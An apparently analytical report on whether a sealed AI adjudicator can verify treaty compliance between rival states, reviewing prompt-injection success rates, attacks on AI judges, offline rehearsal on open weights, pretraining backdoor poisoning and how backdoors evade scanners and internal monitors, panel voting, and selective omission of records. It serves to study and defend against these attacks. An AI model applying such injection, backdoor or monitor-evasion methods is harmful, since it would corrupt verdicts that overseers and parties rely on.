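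Some attacks need neither an instruction nor an elaborate string. The survey also covers work by Zhao and colleagues on models that check whether an answer is correct. A submission containing only a punctuation mark or the opening words of a line of reasoning, with no answer, could be approved up to 80% of the time. The models included several large proprietary ones.

A party with influence over the model's training could go further and teach it to respond to a trigger, such as a rare word or a style of writing. When Tong and colleagues poisoned 1% of a judge's training data, the attacker's score roughly tripled whenever the trigger was present. A could exploit this only if it had influenced the model's training before B agreed to the model, which is conceivable if the model's developer is in A's country.

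### Injection rates for models of late 2026

Most figures on these attacks against current models concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or writing code. The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, trying to make the agent leak data, delete files or send money. Gray Swan supplies many of the attacks, and the usual measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

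Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives such rates, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. Gray Swan released its own public tracker later in the year, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro to those that iAfrica reports.

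| Model | Results published | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | December 2026 | 64.7% |
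| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open-weight) | December 2026 | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's result was 20.0% in one test and 27.0% in the other because the tests used different attack sets. For the same reason, Opus 5's 2.0% can't safely be compared with Astra's 8.5%. In the December tracker, Anthropic's models ranked close behind Google's.

The rate for a single attempt against Opus 5 was 0.2%. OpenAI reports a similar result from an internal test, in which Astra resisted hidden instructions in 99.79% of queries. But that test used an automated attacker of the kind OpenAI also uses to train its models, so the outside test with Gray Swan is more informative.

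The gap between the best closed models and the open ones in the tracker is a problem for A and B, because attestation is more useful with an open model. The two open-weight models in the table failed most of the time within 15 attempts, so an adjudicator built on either would be a poor defence against a rival state.

### How far these rates apply to a sealed adjudicator

Many published attack success rates include the effect of safeguards that the developer runs around the model. VentureBeat reports that skilled attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. If A and B place only the model in the enclave, the 31.5% figure is more relevant. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's next model, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios.

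Results also vary widely with the setting. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Both tasks differ from reading 1,000 private records and ruling on them. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, comes closer because it uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a strategy, but its attackers aim at theft and sabotage.

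A wants a verdict of COMPLIANT, which is much less conspicuous than an agent sending files to a stranger. An agent should never send those files, and both its training and an outside monitor can catch it if it starts to. But COMPLIANT is one of the adjudicator's two normal answers, and the right one for an honest party, so the output wouldn't look suspicious. An attack on a verdict may well succeed more often than an attack on an agent for this reason.

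The sealed adjudicator does limit A to one live attempt, which seems to make the single-attempt rates the right ones to use. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The reported rates are probably lower because nearly every attack failed in some scenarios, while in others one soon succeeded. B cannot tell from the average whether its own adjudicator would be easy or hard to attack. If A can rehearse on a copy, it can find out, and then use the best of thousands of attempts in the live case. The rates for many attempts would then be a better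 estimate of A's chance of success, though they cover only up to 15 or 200 attempts.

A single submission can also hold many injections. In the agent tests, the attacker usually controls one web page, email or document, whereas A writes every record. A could place a different planted text in each of its 1,000 job descriptions, or spread one consistent false story across them all. More planted text might make the attack more likely to succeed, but it might also make the model more likely to detect it, and no published rate shows which effect would be stronger.

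Standard test sets probably understate what a determined attacker can do. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of an Anthropic coding tool that recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. A researcher then used a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. Using more test attacks doesn't necessarily help, because Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

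On these figures, a crude command from A would most likely fail against one of the best closed models, while a prepared attack on an open model would have a good chance of success. It is uncertain whether a prepared attack would work on a strong model, and a successful one might not be discovered in the usual way. When an injection works against an agent, someone eventually notices the missing money or the leaked file, reads the planted text and trains the next model to resist it. Here, B would receive COMPLIANT, and the planted text would stay sealed with the rest of A's records.

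## Should both sides be able to inspect the adjudicator's weights?

A is much more likely to find an instruction that works if it has the adjudicator's weights, because it can then test submissions in private until one produces COMPLIANT. Keeping the weights secret would prevent this, but then neither side could examine the model that will judge it, and each might suspect the other of having rigged it.

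Both main proposals face this dilemma. Shumailov and colleagues point out that putting the adjudicator in a trusted execution environment in effect restricts the parties to open models, because full attestation of a closed model is impractical or even impossible. They also concede that open models let adversaries build deceptive inputs efficiently offline. *Auditor in a box* requires a model that both sides can examine, and assumes that each party may probe an identical copy as much as it likes. Rinberg calls this a major difficulty.

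### What A gains from its own copy

In offline rehearsal, a party tests submissions on its own copy of the adjudicator until one works. A is unusually well placed to do this because it has signed the prompt and the code, can buy the same type of processor, and wrote many of the records itself. It can therefore reproduce the live run closely and need not upload anything until it has a version that passes repeatedly.

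If only one candidate in 10,000 fools the model, A would almost certainly fail with a single blind attempt, but 30,000 independent trials would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one candidate that works. If each trial took a minute, 100 copies of the model would finish them in five hours. Real trials are not fully independent, and some sets of records may resist every attack, but A would discover that in private too and could decide not to risk a submission.

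Rinberg notes that attackers can't reliably inject a model on the first attempt. That does little to protect B if A has already made 30,000 attempts outside the enclave. Rehearsal also helps A bias the adjudicator without planted text, since A can test which records to leave out and how to word the rest.

B can also rehearse attacks on the model before agreeing to it, and reject it if it breaks easily. But B has to practise on invented records, and it must find every serious weakness, whereas A needs only one.

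### Backdoors, and how few documents they take

The best argument for open weights is that they let each side look for bias and hidden behaviour. Nobody can understand billions of numbers by reading them, so inspection means running experiments. B doesn't need the weights to swap the names and languages in test records and see whether the verdicts change. Reading the model's internal state while it works requires the weights, or at least access to a machine that holds them. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) complain in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that developers heavily restrict this deeper access, although anyone can test a leading model through its public interface.

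The most worrying thing B might find is a backdoor, a rule hidden in the weights that makes the model answer COMPLIANT when a trigger appears in A's records and behave normally otherwise. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the model for known backdoors before it enters the enclave.

A would not need to control the developer, because language models learn from text collected from the public web, where A can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text an attacker would have to plant. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each of these documents consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

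With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Those models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

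Making a model produce gibberish is far from making it give a false verdict, but a second experiment by Souly and colleagues comes somewhat closer. They fine-tuned an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But they did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

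Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then trained the models on clean data in later stages to make agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), 51.9% for the middle one (1.7 billion) and 92.7% for the largest (4 billion). When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

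These rates should be discounted somewhat. A gets one live verdict rather than 32, so the comparable rate would be lower. The attack also used about 100 million tokens of poison, more than 200 times as much as Souly's 250 documents. But when Hu and colleagues tried about 500,000 tokens, close to Souly's amount, the largest model's success rate stayed above zero.

The file path is troubling for B because A's logs are full of file paths. If the trigger were the name of one of A's own directories, genuine logs would set off the backdoor, and a filter that looks for planted instructions would find nothing. Early commitments wouldn't help either, because A wouldn't need to alter anything after making them.

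### What a search of the weights can find

Ordinary testing is almost useless for detecting a backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, and Hu and colleagues conclude that such tests don't reveal the problem. B could try guessing triggers, but it is unclear how close a guess has to be. Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor, but *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also activated it and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

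With the weights, B can do much better against simple backdoors:

- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase from the numbers alone, without running the model, in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors. The models were small, at a few hundred million parameters.
- Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, lets a model generate text freely and relies on fragments of the memorised poison turning up. It flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).
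- Other methods watch the model's internal state for signs that a backdoor is firing. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

A state would probably not use a simple backdoor. When Khilar trained models to evade the method, the trigger still stood out at some individual point in each of the eight networks, but the overall ranking no longer identified it. The internal detectors that did well on the simple trigger did less well on one that depended on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger, and that text would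 not have activated the backdoor. A trigger can also consist of several short strings scattered across an interaction, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. A could put each string in a different job record.

A backdoor can also leave the model's internal state looking normal. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open model, planted a harmless backdoor in which nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the model assembles the trigger in its first layers, but a simple probe for the language still classifies the text as English through much of the rest of the network. A monitor that checked the model's internal state for a COMPLIANT verdict forming too early could miss a backdoor for a similar reason.

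Still, timing favours the inspector. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can examine the finished model afterwards. A can train its backdoor to evade existing scanners, but it can't easily prepare for ones invented later. B could keep a copy of the weights and rescan them each year, before relying on another verdict.

### The case for a closed model

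A reader of *Auditor in a box* proposed a closed model as an alternative, arguing that A would find it much harder to optimise against. The reader also doubted that both sides have to trust the model, and suggested that it might be enough if the auditor does. In the example, B relies on the verdict about A, so B could choose or even build the closed model that reads A's records, without ever showing the model to A.

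The advantage lasts only as long as A has no other access to the model. If B picks a commercial model, A can buy access and rehearse through the public interface, since some methods of finding attacks need only the model's answers. A could also practise on similar open models and hope that the attack works on the adjudicator too. The worst case is that A steals the weights, because A could then rehearse as freely as with an open model while B believed that A couldn't.

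Some forms of attestation are possible even with closed weights. The hardware can sign a fingerprint of weights that neither A nor B has seen, and the 2026 trial with Google's Gemini showed that an enclave can run a closed model on questions hidden from its developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the organisers expect this secrecy to matter most in evaluations for cybersecurity or by government bodies. If a third party supplied the adjudicator, B could test it with secret questions and later confirm from the fingerprint that the same model judged A. But this wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because backdoored models pass ordinary tests.

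The enclave could let the parties inspect the weights without handing them over. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could examine private code or a private model inside an enclave and report whether it breaks agreed rules, though they call the result a "soft guarantee". A scanner like Khilar's could run in the same way. The parties would have to limit its output strictly, because a program that A described as a scanner could search for a working injection and send it out. A pass-or-fail answer would be much safer than even a short text output, because a four-token phrase takes up only about 68 bits and four-word phrases have fooled some AI judges.

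A's main objection to a closed model would be the same reader's concern that the model could signal secrets to B through false accusations. The reader replied that this may be acceptable, since at most a few bits would get out, and that a panel of models could make even this difficult.

The reply is right about the quantity of information, but even a single bit can be valuable if it reveals whether A has adopted a technique that B is worried about. An appeal might clear A of the accusation, but by then B would already know whether A had adopted the technique. B might also want the false accusation as a pretext for leaving the agreement. A would therefore want appeals to go to a model that B doesn't control. If that model were open, A could rehearse its appeal.

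### Five models and a majority vote

In the reader's panel of five models from five countries, three would have to collude to leak one bit of information. The panel should also make A's attack harder, but how much harder depends on whether the models fail on the same inputs.

Suppose that a manipulated submission fools each model with probability 0.3. If the failures are independent, the chance that it fools at least three is

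$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.3^{j}\, 0.7^{5-j} \approx 0.16$$

The panel reduces A's chance from 30% to about 16%, but if the same submissions fool all five models, the chance stays at 30%.

The parties could also require more than a simple majority for a COMPLIANT verdict. The table assumes that each model wrongly flags an honest party 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Votes needed for COMPLIANT | A fools the panel, independent failures | A fools the panel, all fail together | Honest party flagged | Rogue models needed to force a false alarm |
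|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 30% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 30% | 2% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 30% | 23% | 1 |

Stricter voting rules protect B very well if the failures are independent, but they make false alarms more common and make it easier for a rogue model to send a signal by raising one. If the vote must be unanimous, a single model loyal to B could send such a signal.

A panel that decides by simple majority can fail more often than it would if all five models always failed together. A needs only three votes, so fooling a fourth model gains nothing. If half of the submissions fooled exactly three models and the rest fooled none, the models would fail 30% of the time on average, but the panel would fail 50% of the time. An attacker who can rehearse against all five models would aim for something like this.

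The models on a panel may not fail independently, because attacks sometimes transfer between models. Maloyan's worked on a second open model up to 62.6% of the time. If A tailored an attack to one model on the panel and it carried over to each of the others independently at that rate, it would win a majority 85% of the time. At a transfer rate of 30%, it would still win 35% of the time. Li and colleagues found that strings searched on one model transferred poorly, which favours the panel, but that hand-written templates transferred better. Templates probably transfer because they exploit habits that most language models learn, such as deferring to text that looks like an official instruction.

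The question put to the panel can also cause shared errors. In Li and colleagues' comparisons, judges under attack failed about 70% of the time on summaries and about 30% on logic and mathematics. If five models each fail 70% of the time, a majority of them fails 84% of the time, even if their failures are independent. Voting reduces errors only if each model is right more often than not. A panel would therefore help least with questions of interpretation, even though B most needs help with those.

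A third reason is that developers in different countries collect much of the same public web data. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiments knew nothing about the models' architecture or later training, and the same kinds of poisoned document worked on models of all three sizes. If A published such documents, several of the five developers might unknowingly train on them. Their models would then share a trigger, and using models from five countries would give little protection against it.

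These are indirect signs. A proper test would give the same manipulated records to models from several countries and count how often they give the same wrong verdict. Until someone runs that test on the actual panel, B should treat the 16% as optimistic.

### Drawing the model after A has committed

*Auditor in a box* proposes a compromise that keeps the weights open. A and B can inspect several interchangeable models, but trusted randomness picks one only at run time, so A can't know in advance which one will be used.

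The order of the steps is crucial, because A could adapt its submission to the draw if it saw the result first:

1. A commits to its submission by publishing a fingerprint.
2. A and B each choose a random number and publish a commitment to it.
3. Both reveal their numbers, and the remainder of the sum after division by the number of candidates picks the model.

Neither side can steer the result if the other's number is truly random. But whoever reveals second learns the result first, so A might claim a technical fault whenever it disliked the result. The agreement would have to count a missing number or an interrupted run as a failed check.

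A needs to break all the candidate models at once only to be certain of success, although Rinberg says any working injection would have to do so. If a submission fools $m$ of $k$ candidates, A's chance is $m/k$, so an attack that works on one model in five succeeds 20% of the time. If each of the five has a 30% chance of being fooled, A's chance is 30%, whether or not the models fail together. Drawing one model at random is therefore no better on average than using a single fixed model, and it is worse than a majority vote among models that fail independently.

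The advantage of a random draw is that A can no longer use rehearsal to be sure of the verdict. Suppose A has found a submission that fools three of the five. Under a majority vote, A would know in advance that it would win. Under a random draw, it would have a 40% chance of a NOT COMPLIANT verdict, which may be enough to deter A if that verdict has serious consequences.

A would respond by searching for an insertion $s$ that works well across the whole pool:

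$$s^* = \arg\max_{s} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(\text{COMPLIANT} \mid M_j, \pi,\; x \text{ with } s \text{ inserted})$$

where $M_j$ is the $j$-th candidate model. Each trial now costs about $k$ times as much, which a state can afford. The success rate should fall if attacks transfer poorly, but phrases that work on many models would survive.

The parties could also draw the prompt at random, since they can easily write hundreds of versions of the same question. This would hinder an attack that depends on exact wording. But Li and colleagues found that some prompts leave a model much easier to attack than others, and a random draw only averages the strong prompts with the weak ones. The same goes for models, so every candidate model has to be good enough to judge alone.

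Combining the draw with a vote works better than either alone. Suppose the pool has ten models and A's submission fools six of them. Drawing a single model gives A a 60% chance of winning. If the parties draw three different models and require all three to answer COMPLIANT, A's chance falls to 17%, and A still can't know beforehand whether it will win. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per model, an honest A would be flagged about 14% of the time, so this design needs a working appeals process.

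Rinberg also suggests leaving the main model open and letting each side add a secret filter in front of it. B's filter would look for prompt injection in A's records. It could read the records but not change them, and it could output only a few bits. A couldn't test an attack on the filter beforehand, and Rinberg expects the risk of being caught to make an attempt irrational. The filter could leak A's secrets through false alarms, just as a closed model could, so A would have to accept that risk. B would also need to replace the filter from time to time, because each pass or fail would give A a clue about what the filter detects.

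## What can a party achieve by choosing which true records to submit?

A can also win by choosing which true records to submit, without planting an instruction or rehearsing on a copy of the model. The simplest way takes no skill. A uploads 200 clean records from its 1,000 job records and withholds the other 800, including the 12 for jobs that broke the cap.

Suppose B thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of a breach. The adjudicator reads the 200 records without a single mistake and finds nothing wrong. B should still put the chance of a breach at 20%. A developer that kept to the cap could certainly produce 200 clean records, but so could one that broke it 12 times, since it has 988 clean records to choose from. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

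$$P(\text{breach} \mid \text{200 clean records}) = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 1} = 0.2$$

The two 1s are the probabilities that a guilty developer and an innocent developer could submit such a batch. A better model would not change either. If the 200 had been a random sample, a clean result would have cut B's estimate to under 2%, because a random sample would miss all 12 oversized jobs only about 7% of the time.

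A can also choose which records about a single job to submit. If the question is whether five jobs were really one, A can submit all five job records and leave out an engineer's message explaining how the jobs fit together.

### Why silence can amount to a confession

B may be able to learn something from the 800 missing records, even though nobody has read them. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out what a sceptical reader should infer when a party withholds evidence, assuming the party can't forge any. They concluded that the party ends up revealing everything, a result known as unravelling.

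Suppose A has run 0, 8 or 12 oversized jobs, and B considers each number equally likely. A can open all its records and prove the true number, or stay silent. The more oversized jobs B believes in, the harsher its response, so A wants B to believe in as few as possible. The argument then goes in steps:

1. If B assumed that a silent A was average, it would put the number at about 6.7. An A with no oversized jobs would do better by proving it, so it opens its records. An A with 8 or 12 stays silent.
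2. B can work this out. Silence now means 8 or 12, an average of 10, so an A with 8 does better by proving that it has only 8.
3. Only an A with 12 is left, and B treats every silent A as having 12. The worst offender gains nothing by hiding.

With a yes-or-no verdict, the argument takes only one step. If a compliant A would submit all 1,000 of its records, an A that submits only 200 has something to hide, and B should read the partial submission as NOT COMPLIANT.

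The argument assumes that A loses little by disclosing its records. Without a sealed adjudicator, A could refuse to open them because they contain trade secrets, and it would refuse even if it were innocent. The enclave removes most of that excuse. But A might still say that it doesn't trust the hardware with its most sensitive jobs, and between rival states that would be believable.

### When B cannot tell whether a record exists

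Unravelling also assumes that B knows A has the evidence. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a party can gain by withholding evidence if the reader thinks there may be nothing to disclose. In the three-number example, suppose there is a 30% chance that A's logs no longer exist, whatever A did. If A is silent, either the logs are gone or they show 12 breaches, and B's best estimate is 9. A still does better by disclosing logs that show 8 breaches, but now gains by withholding logs that show 12.

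The same reasoning applies to the 200 records. Let $r$ be the chance that a compliant A would submit an equally incomplete set, perhaps because disks failed or somebody cleared old logs. If a guilty A always submits such a set, then

$$P(\text{breach} \mid \text{incomplete but clean}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,r}$$

| Chance that an innocent A's records would be this incomplete | Chance of a breach, given clean but incomplete records |
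|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

If the rate of innocent gaps is 0%, A's silence proves guilt, as in unravelling, and if it is 100%, B learns nothing from silence, as in the original example. Most of the drop in what B learns happens at low rates, so even a modest rate of innocent gaps makes a guilty A's silence considerably less incriminating.

A has some control over $r$. If A deletes routine logs after 30 days, and has done so since the agreement began, an incomplete set becomes normal. B can't later hold the missing logs against A unless the agreement says which records A must keep.

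B could probably detect 800 missing jobs from outside evidence such as electricity use, but not 12, so the smaller omission is much safer for A.

In 1986, Milgrom and John Roberts asked what happens if the reader isn't sophisticated enough to be suspicious of silence. They found that such a reader can still reach the right decision if informed parties with opposing interests compete to persuade it, because one side will want to reveal a fact that another wants to hide. B has the opposing interest, but it has never seen A's records and can't tell the adjudicator what is missing, so the adjudicator has to be suspicious of omissions without B's help.

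### Hidden preferences are a different problem

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no trading scheme can ensure that a buyer and a seller make every worthwhile deal if each alone knows what the goods are worth to it, both can walk away, and no outsider subsidises the trade. Each side gains by misstating its price. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, even the best scheme completes a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, so it misses some deals that would benefit both sides.

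That theorem is about how much each party values something, which no log file can prove. Whether A broke the cap is a question about past events, which left traces in records, power bills and chips. A can hide those traces, but better evidence can reveal them, and nothing in the theorem rules that out. The theorem would become relevant if A and B also asked the sealed system to negotiate where the cap should be. Each side would then have a reason to misstate how much a higher or lower cap was worth to it, and even complete records would not show the true value.

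### How natural a chosen sample can look

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) tested whether a hand-picked batch of records would look odd, in a setting close to that of A and B. A decision-maker that treats two groups unequally publishes some of its past decisions as proof of fairness. An auditor computes a fairness score from the published cases, and an inspector checks whether they look like a natural sample.

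In a simulated example, a lender approves loans for applicants with incomes above a threshold but sets a lower threshold for one group. On a scale of incomes from 0 to 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.3, so the lender approves about 50% of one group and 70% of the other. The lender then publishes 200 of its 1,000 decisions.

To look fair, the lender can publish about 60 approvals and 40 refusals from each group. An honest sample of 100 people from each group would contain about 50 approvals in one group and 70 in the other, so the lender has to swap only about ten cases per group.

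A crude method draws the required number of approvals and refusals at random. This gives the right approval rates but distorts the incomes within each group, which the inspector can notice. The stealthy method chooses cases that meet the same quotas while keeping the overall distribution as close as possible to the original. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Computing the best selection takes a few seconds for a few thousand records.

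The inspector in this experiment had advantages that a real one would lack. It knew that income was the only feature that mattered, and it had the incomes of 200 other applicants from the same population for comparison. Both methods cut the gap in approval rates from 20 percentage points to less than 10. When the lender aimed for 60% approval, the inspector's tests flagged the stealthy sample about 5% of the time, which is how often they would flag an honest one.

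Fukuchi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. COMPAS is a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, and journalists had shown that its scores differed by race. Fukuchi and colleagues used the stealthy method to pick 2,000 of 4,000 COMPAS records, which made the scores look much fairer. At the best setting, the chosen records were as close to a set of held-out records as honest random samples were. The method also worked on a classifier trained on income data, where they chose 2,000 of 20,000 decisions.

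A's task is easier than the lender's, because A only has to drop 12 records, while the lender has to correct a bias that runs through all its decisions. With two samples of 200, the inspector's test raises an alarm only if the two cumulative curves are about 14 percentage points apart somewhere. Removing 12 jobs out of 1,000 moves the curve of job sizes by at most 1.2 points, so the test would almost never detect the omission. Tests that compare many features at once were so weak in the experiments that Fukuchi and colleagues did not rely on them. Total computing time would be a better check if B could measure it independently, because the 12 oversized jobs may account for a large share of it.

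### How sceptical people are about silence

Even where withholding a record should in theory reveal that it is unfavorable, this works only if the reader draws that inference. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with volunteers in a simple game. One player had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and the other had to act on what they were told. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence. The informed players predicted their reactions accurately on average, so withholding bad news was a sensible strategy.

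The volunteers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. B would never get that feedback, because it never finds out whether a COMPLIANT verdict is true or false. An adjudicator that carries nothing over between runs would not learn from experience either.

The game was also simpler than A's situation. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points out that the informed player had a single fact to disclose or withhold, while real senders often choose among many. A reader who notices when the only relevant fact is missing may not notice when 12 facts out of 1,000 are missing.

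Wishful thinking can make selective disclosure more effective. In Hagenbach and Saucet's *Motivated Skepticism*, people playing disclosure games were less sceptical when the sceptical conclusion was unflattering to themselves. B's officials might similarly be less sceptical of a gap in A's records if they had staked their careers on the agreement, although the experiments did not involve officials or treaties.

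### How well language models notice what is missing

A language model has to notice a gap before it can draw any conclusion from it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, then asking them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub. Models were graded with an F1 score, which rises when a model finds missing items and falls when it names items that are still there. A perfect score is 100.

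The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2. On code changes, which most resemble A's logs, no model scored above 40.0. Extra reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% on average. When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored at least 86 on code changes and nearly 99.5 on poems.

Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss deletions because they work out what matters by comparing each token with the others, and a deleted line leaves no token to compare. In support of this, putting a visible marker at each gap improved scores by 35.7% on average. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, and A would remove only about one item in 80, compared with about one in ten in the benchmark.

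These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the easier parts of the test may no longer be hard. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a machine-readable format for describing benchmarks, includes a re-run. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, has a page titled *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* (2026) that lists the re-run at about 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences, but only 23 or 45 on code changes, depending on how the test program was produced. The page lists the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than the best models in the original test, so the label may be wrong and the figures need confirmation.

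If the adjudicator had a trustworthy list of all 1,000 jobs, a few lines of ordinary code could spot the gap by comparing two lists, without a language model. Omissions are harder to detect when finding them requires understanding what the records mean, as with the missing message about the five jobs. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies omissions of this kind in medicine, where AI systems write up consultations and a second model checks the notes against the transcript. The researchers' company runs judges like these.

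One study took notes that had been checked against transcripts, then removed one fact from some and added or altered one in others. It measured how often an AI judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. When the judge saw only one note, as it would in practice, the design that best distinguished notes with omissions from intact ones flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the intact notes.

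The main tests used one GPT-family model with its reasoning turned off. A Gemini-family model showed the same gap between detecting added facts and detecting missing ones, though one design flagged about 20% of the incomplete notes at a false-alarm rate below 4%. People may not have this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, finding roughly a quarter to a third of each.

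Rewording the prompt, asking several times and optimising the prompt automatically made little useful difference with the same amount of computation. It helped more to have the judge first list every fact the transcript established and then check whether the note included each one. This replaced a vague question about gaps with many specific ones. A multi-step version caught 24.6% of the incomplete notes, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A single prompt with a larger reasoning budget caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

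Suppose an adjudicator did as well as the multi-step version, and B initially put the chance that A had left out something incriminating at 20%. An alarm would raise B's estimate to about 70%, but the absence of an alarm would lower it only to about 16%. Even these figures overstate how well the adjudicator would do, because the medical judge had a complete transcript to make its list from. The adjudicator has only the documents that A chose to submit, so it would need another source for its list of what ought to be there.

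### Whether language models read silence sceptically

A model that notices a gap can still be misled if it assumes the missing facts are ordinary. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested a similar situation with a game called MixTalk. One model knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and writes a message meant to impress another model. The receiving model can check a few of the claims and must then estimate every fact, including those the message left out.

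For the missing facts, a sceptical reader should guess below the average. Mahmud and colleagues measure this as pessimism, the total amount by which the receiver's guesses fall short of the average, weighted by importance:

$$\text{pessimism} = \sum_{i \,\text{omitted}} w_i\,(\mu_i - \hat{\theta}_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average value of fact $i$, $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the receiver's guess, and the weights $w_i$ of all the facts add up to one. A pessimism of zero means that, on balance, the receiver guessed average values for the missing facts.

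With 12 facts, the five models tested scored between 0.03 and 0.10. Some of these scores are low partly because several senders left out little. With 24 facts, every sending model left out at least half of the material by importance, and receivers still applied almost no markdown. Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini scored between −0.02 and 0.00 as receivers, so they treated missing facts as if chance had removed them.

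Some of that trust was reasonable, because senders in MixTalk pay a small amount for each claim and may omit a fact just to save money. The models were mostly small, fast versions from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may reason better about omitted facts.

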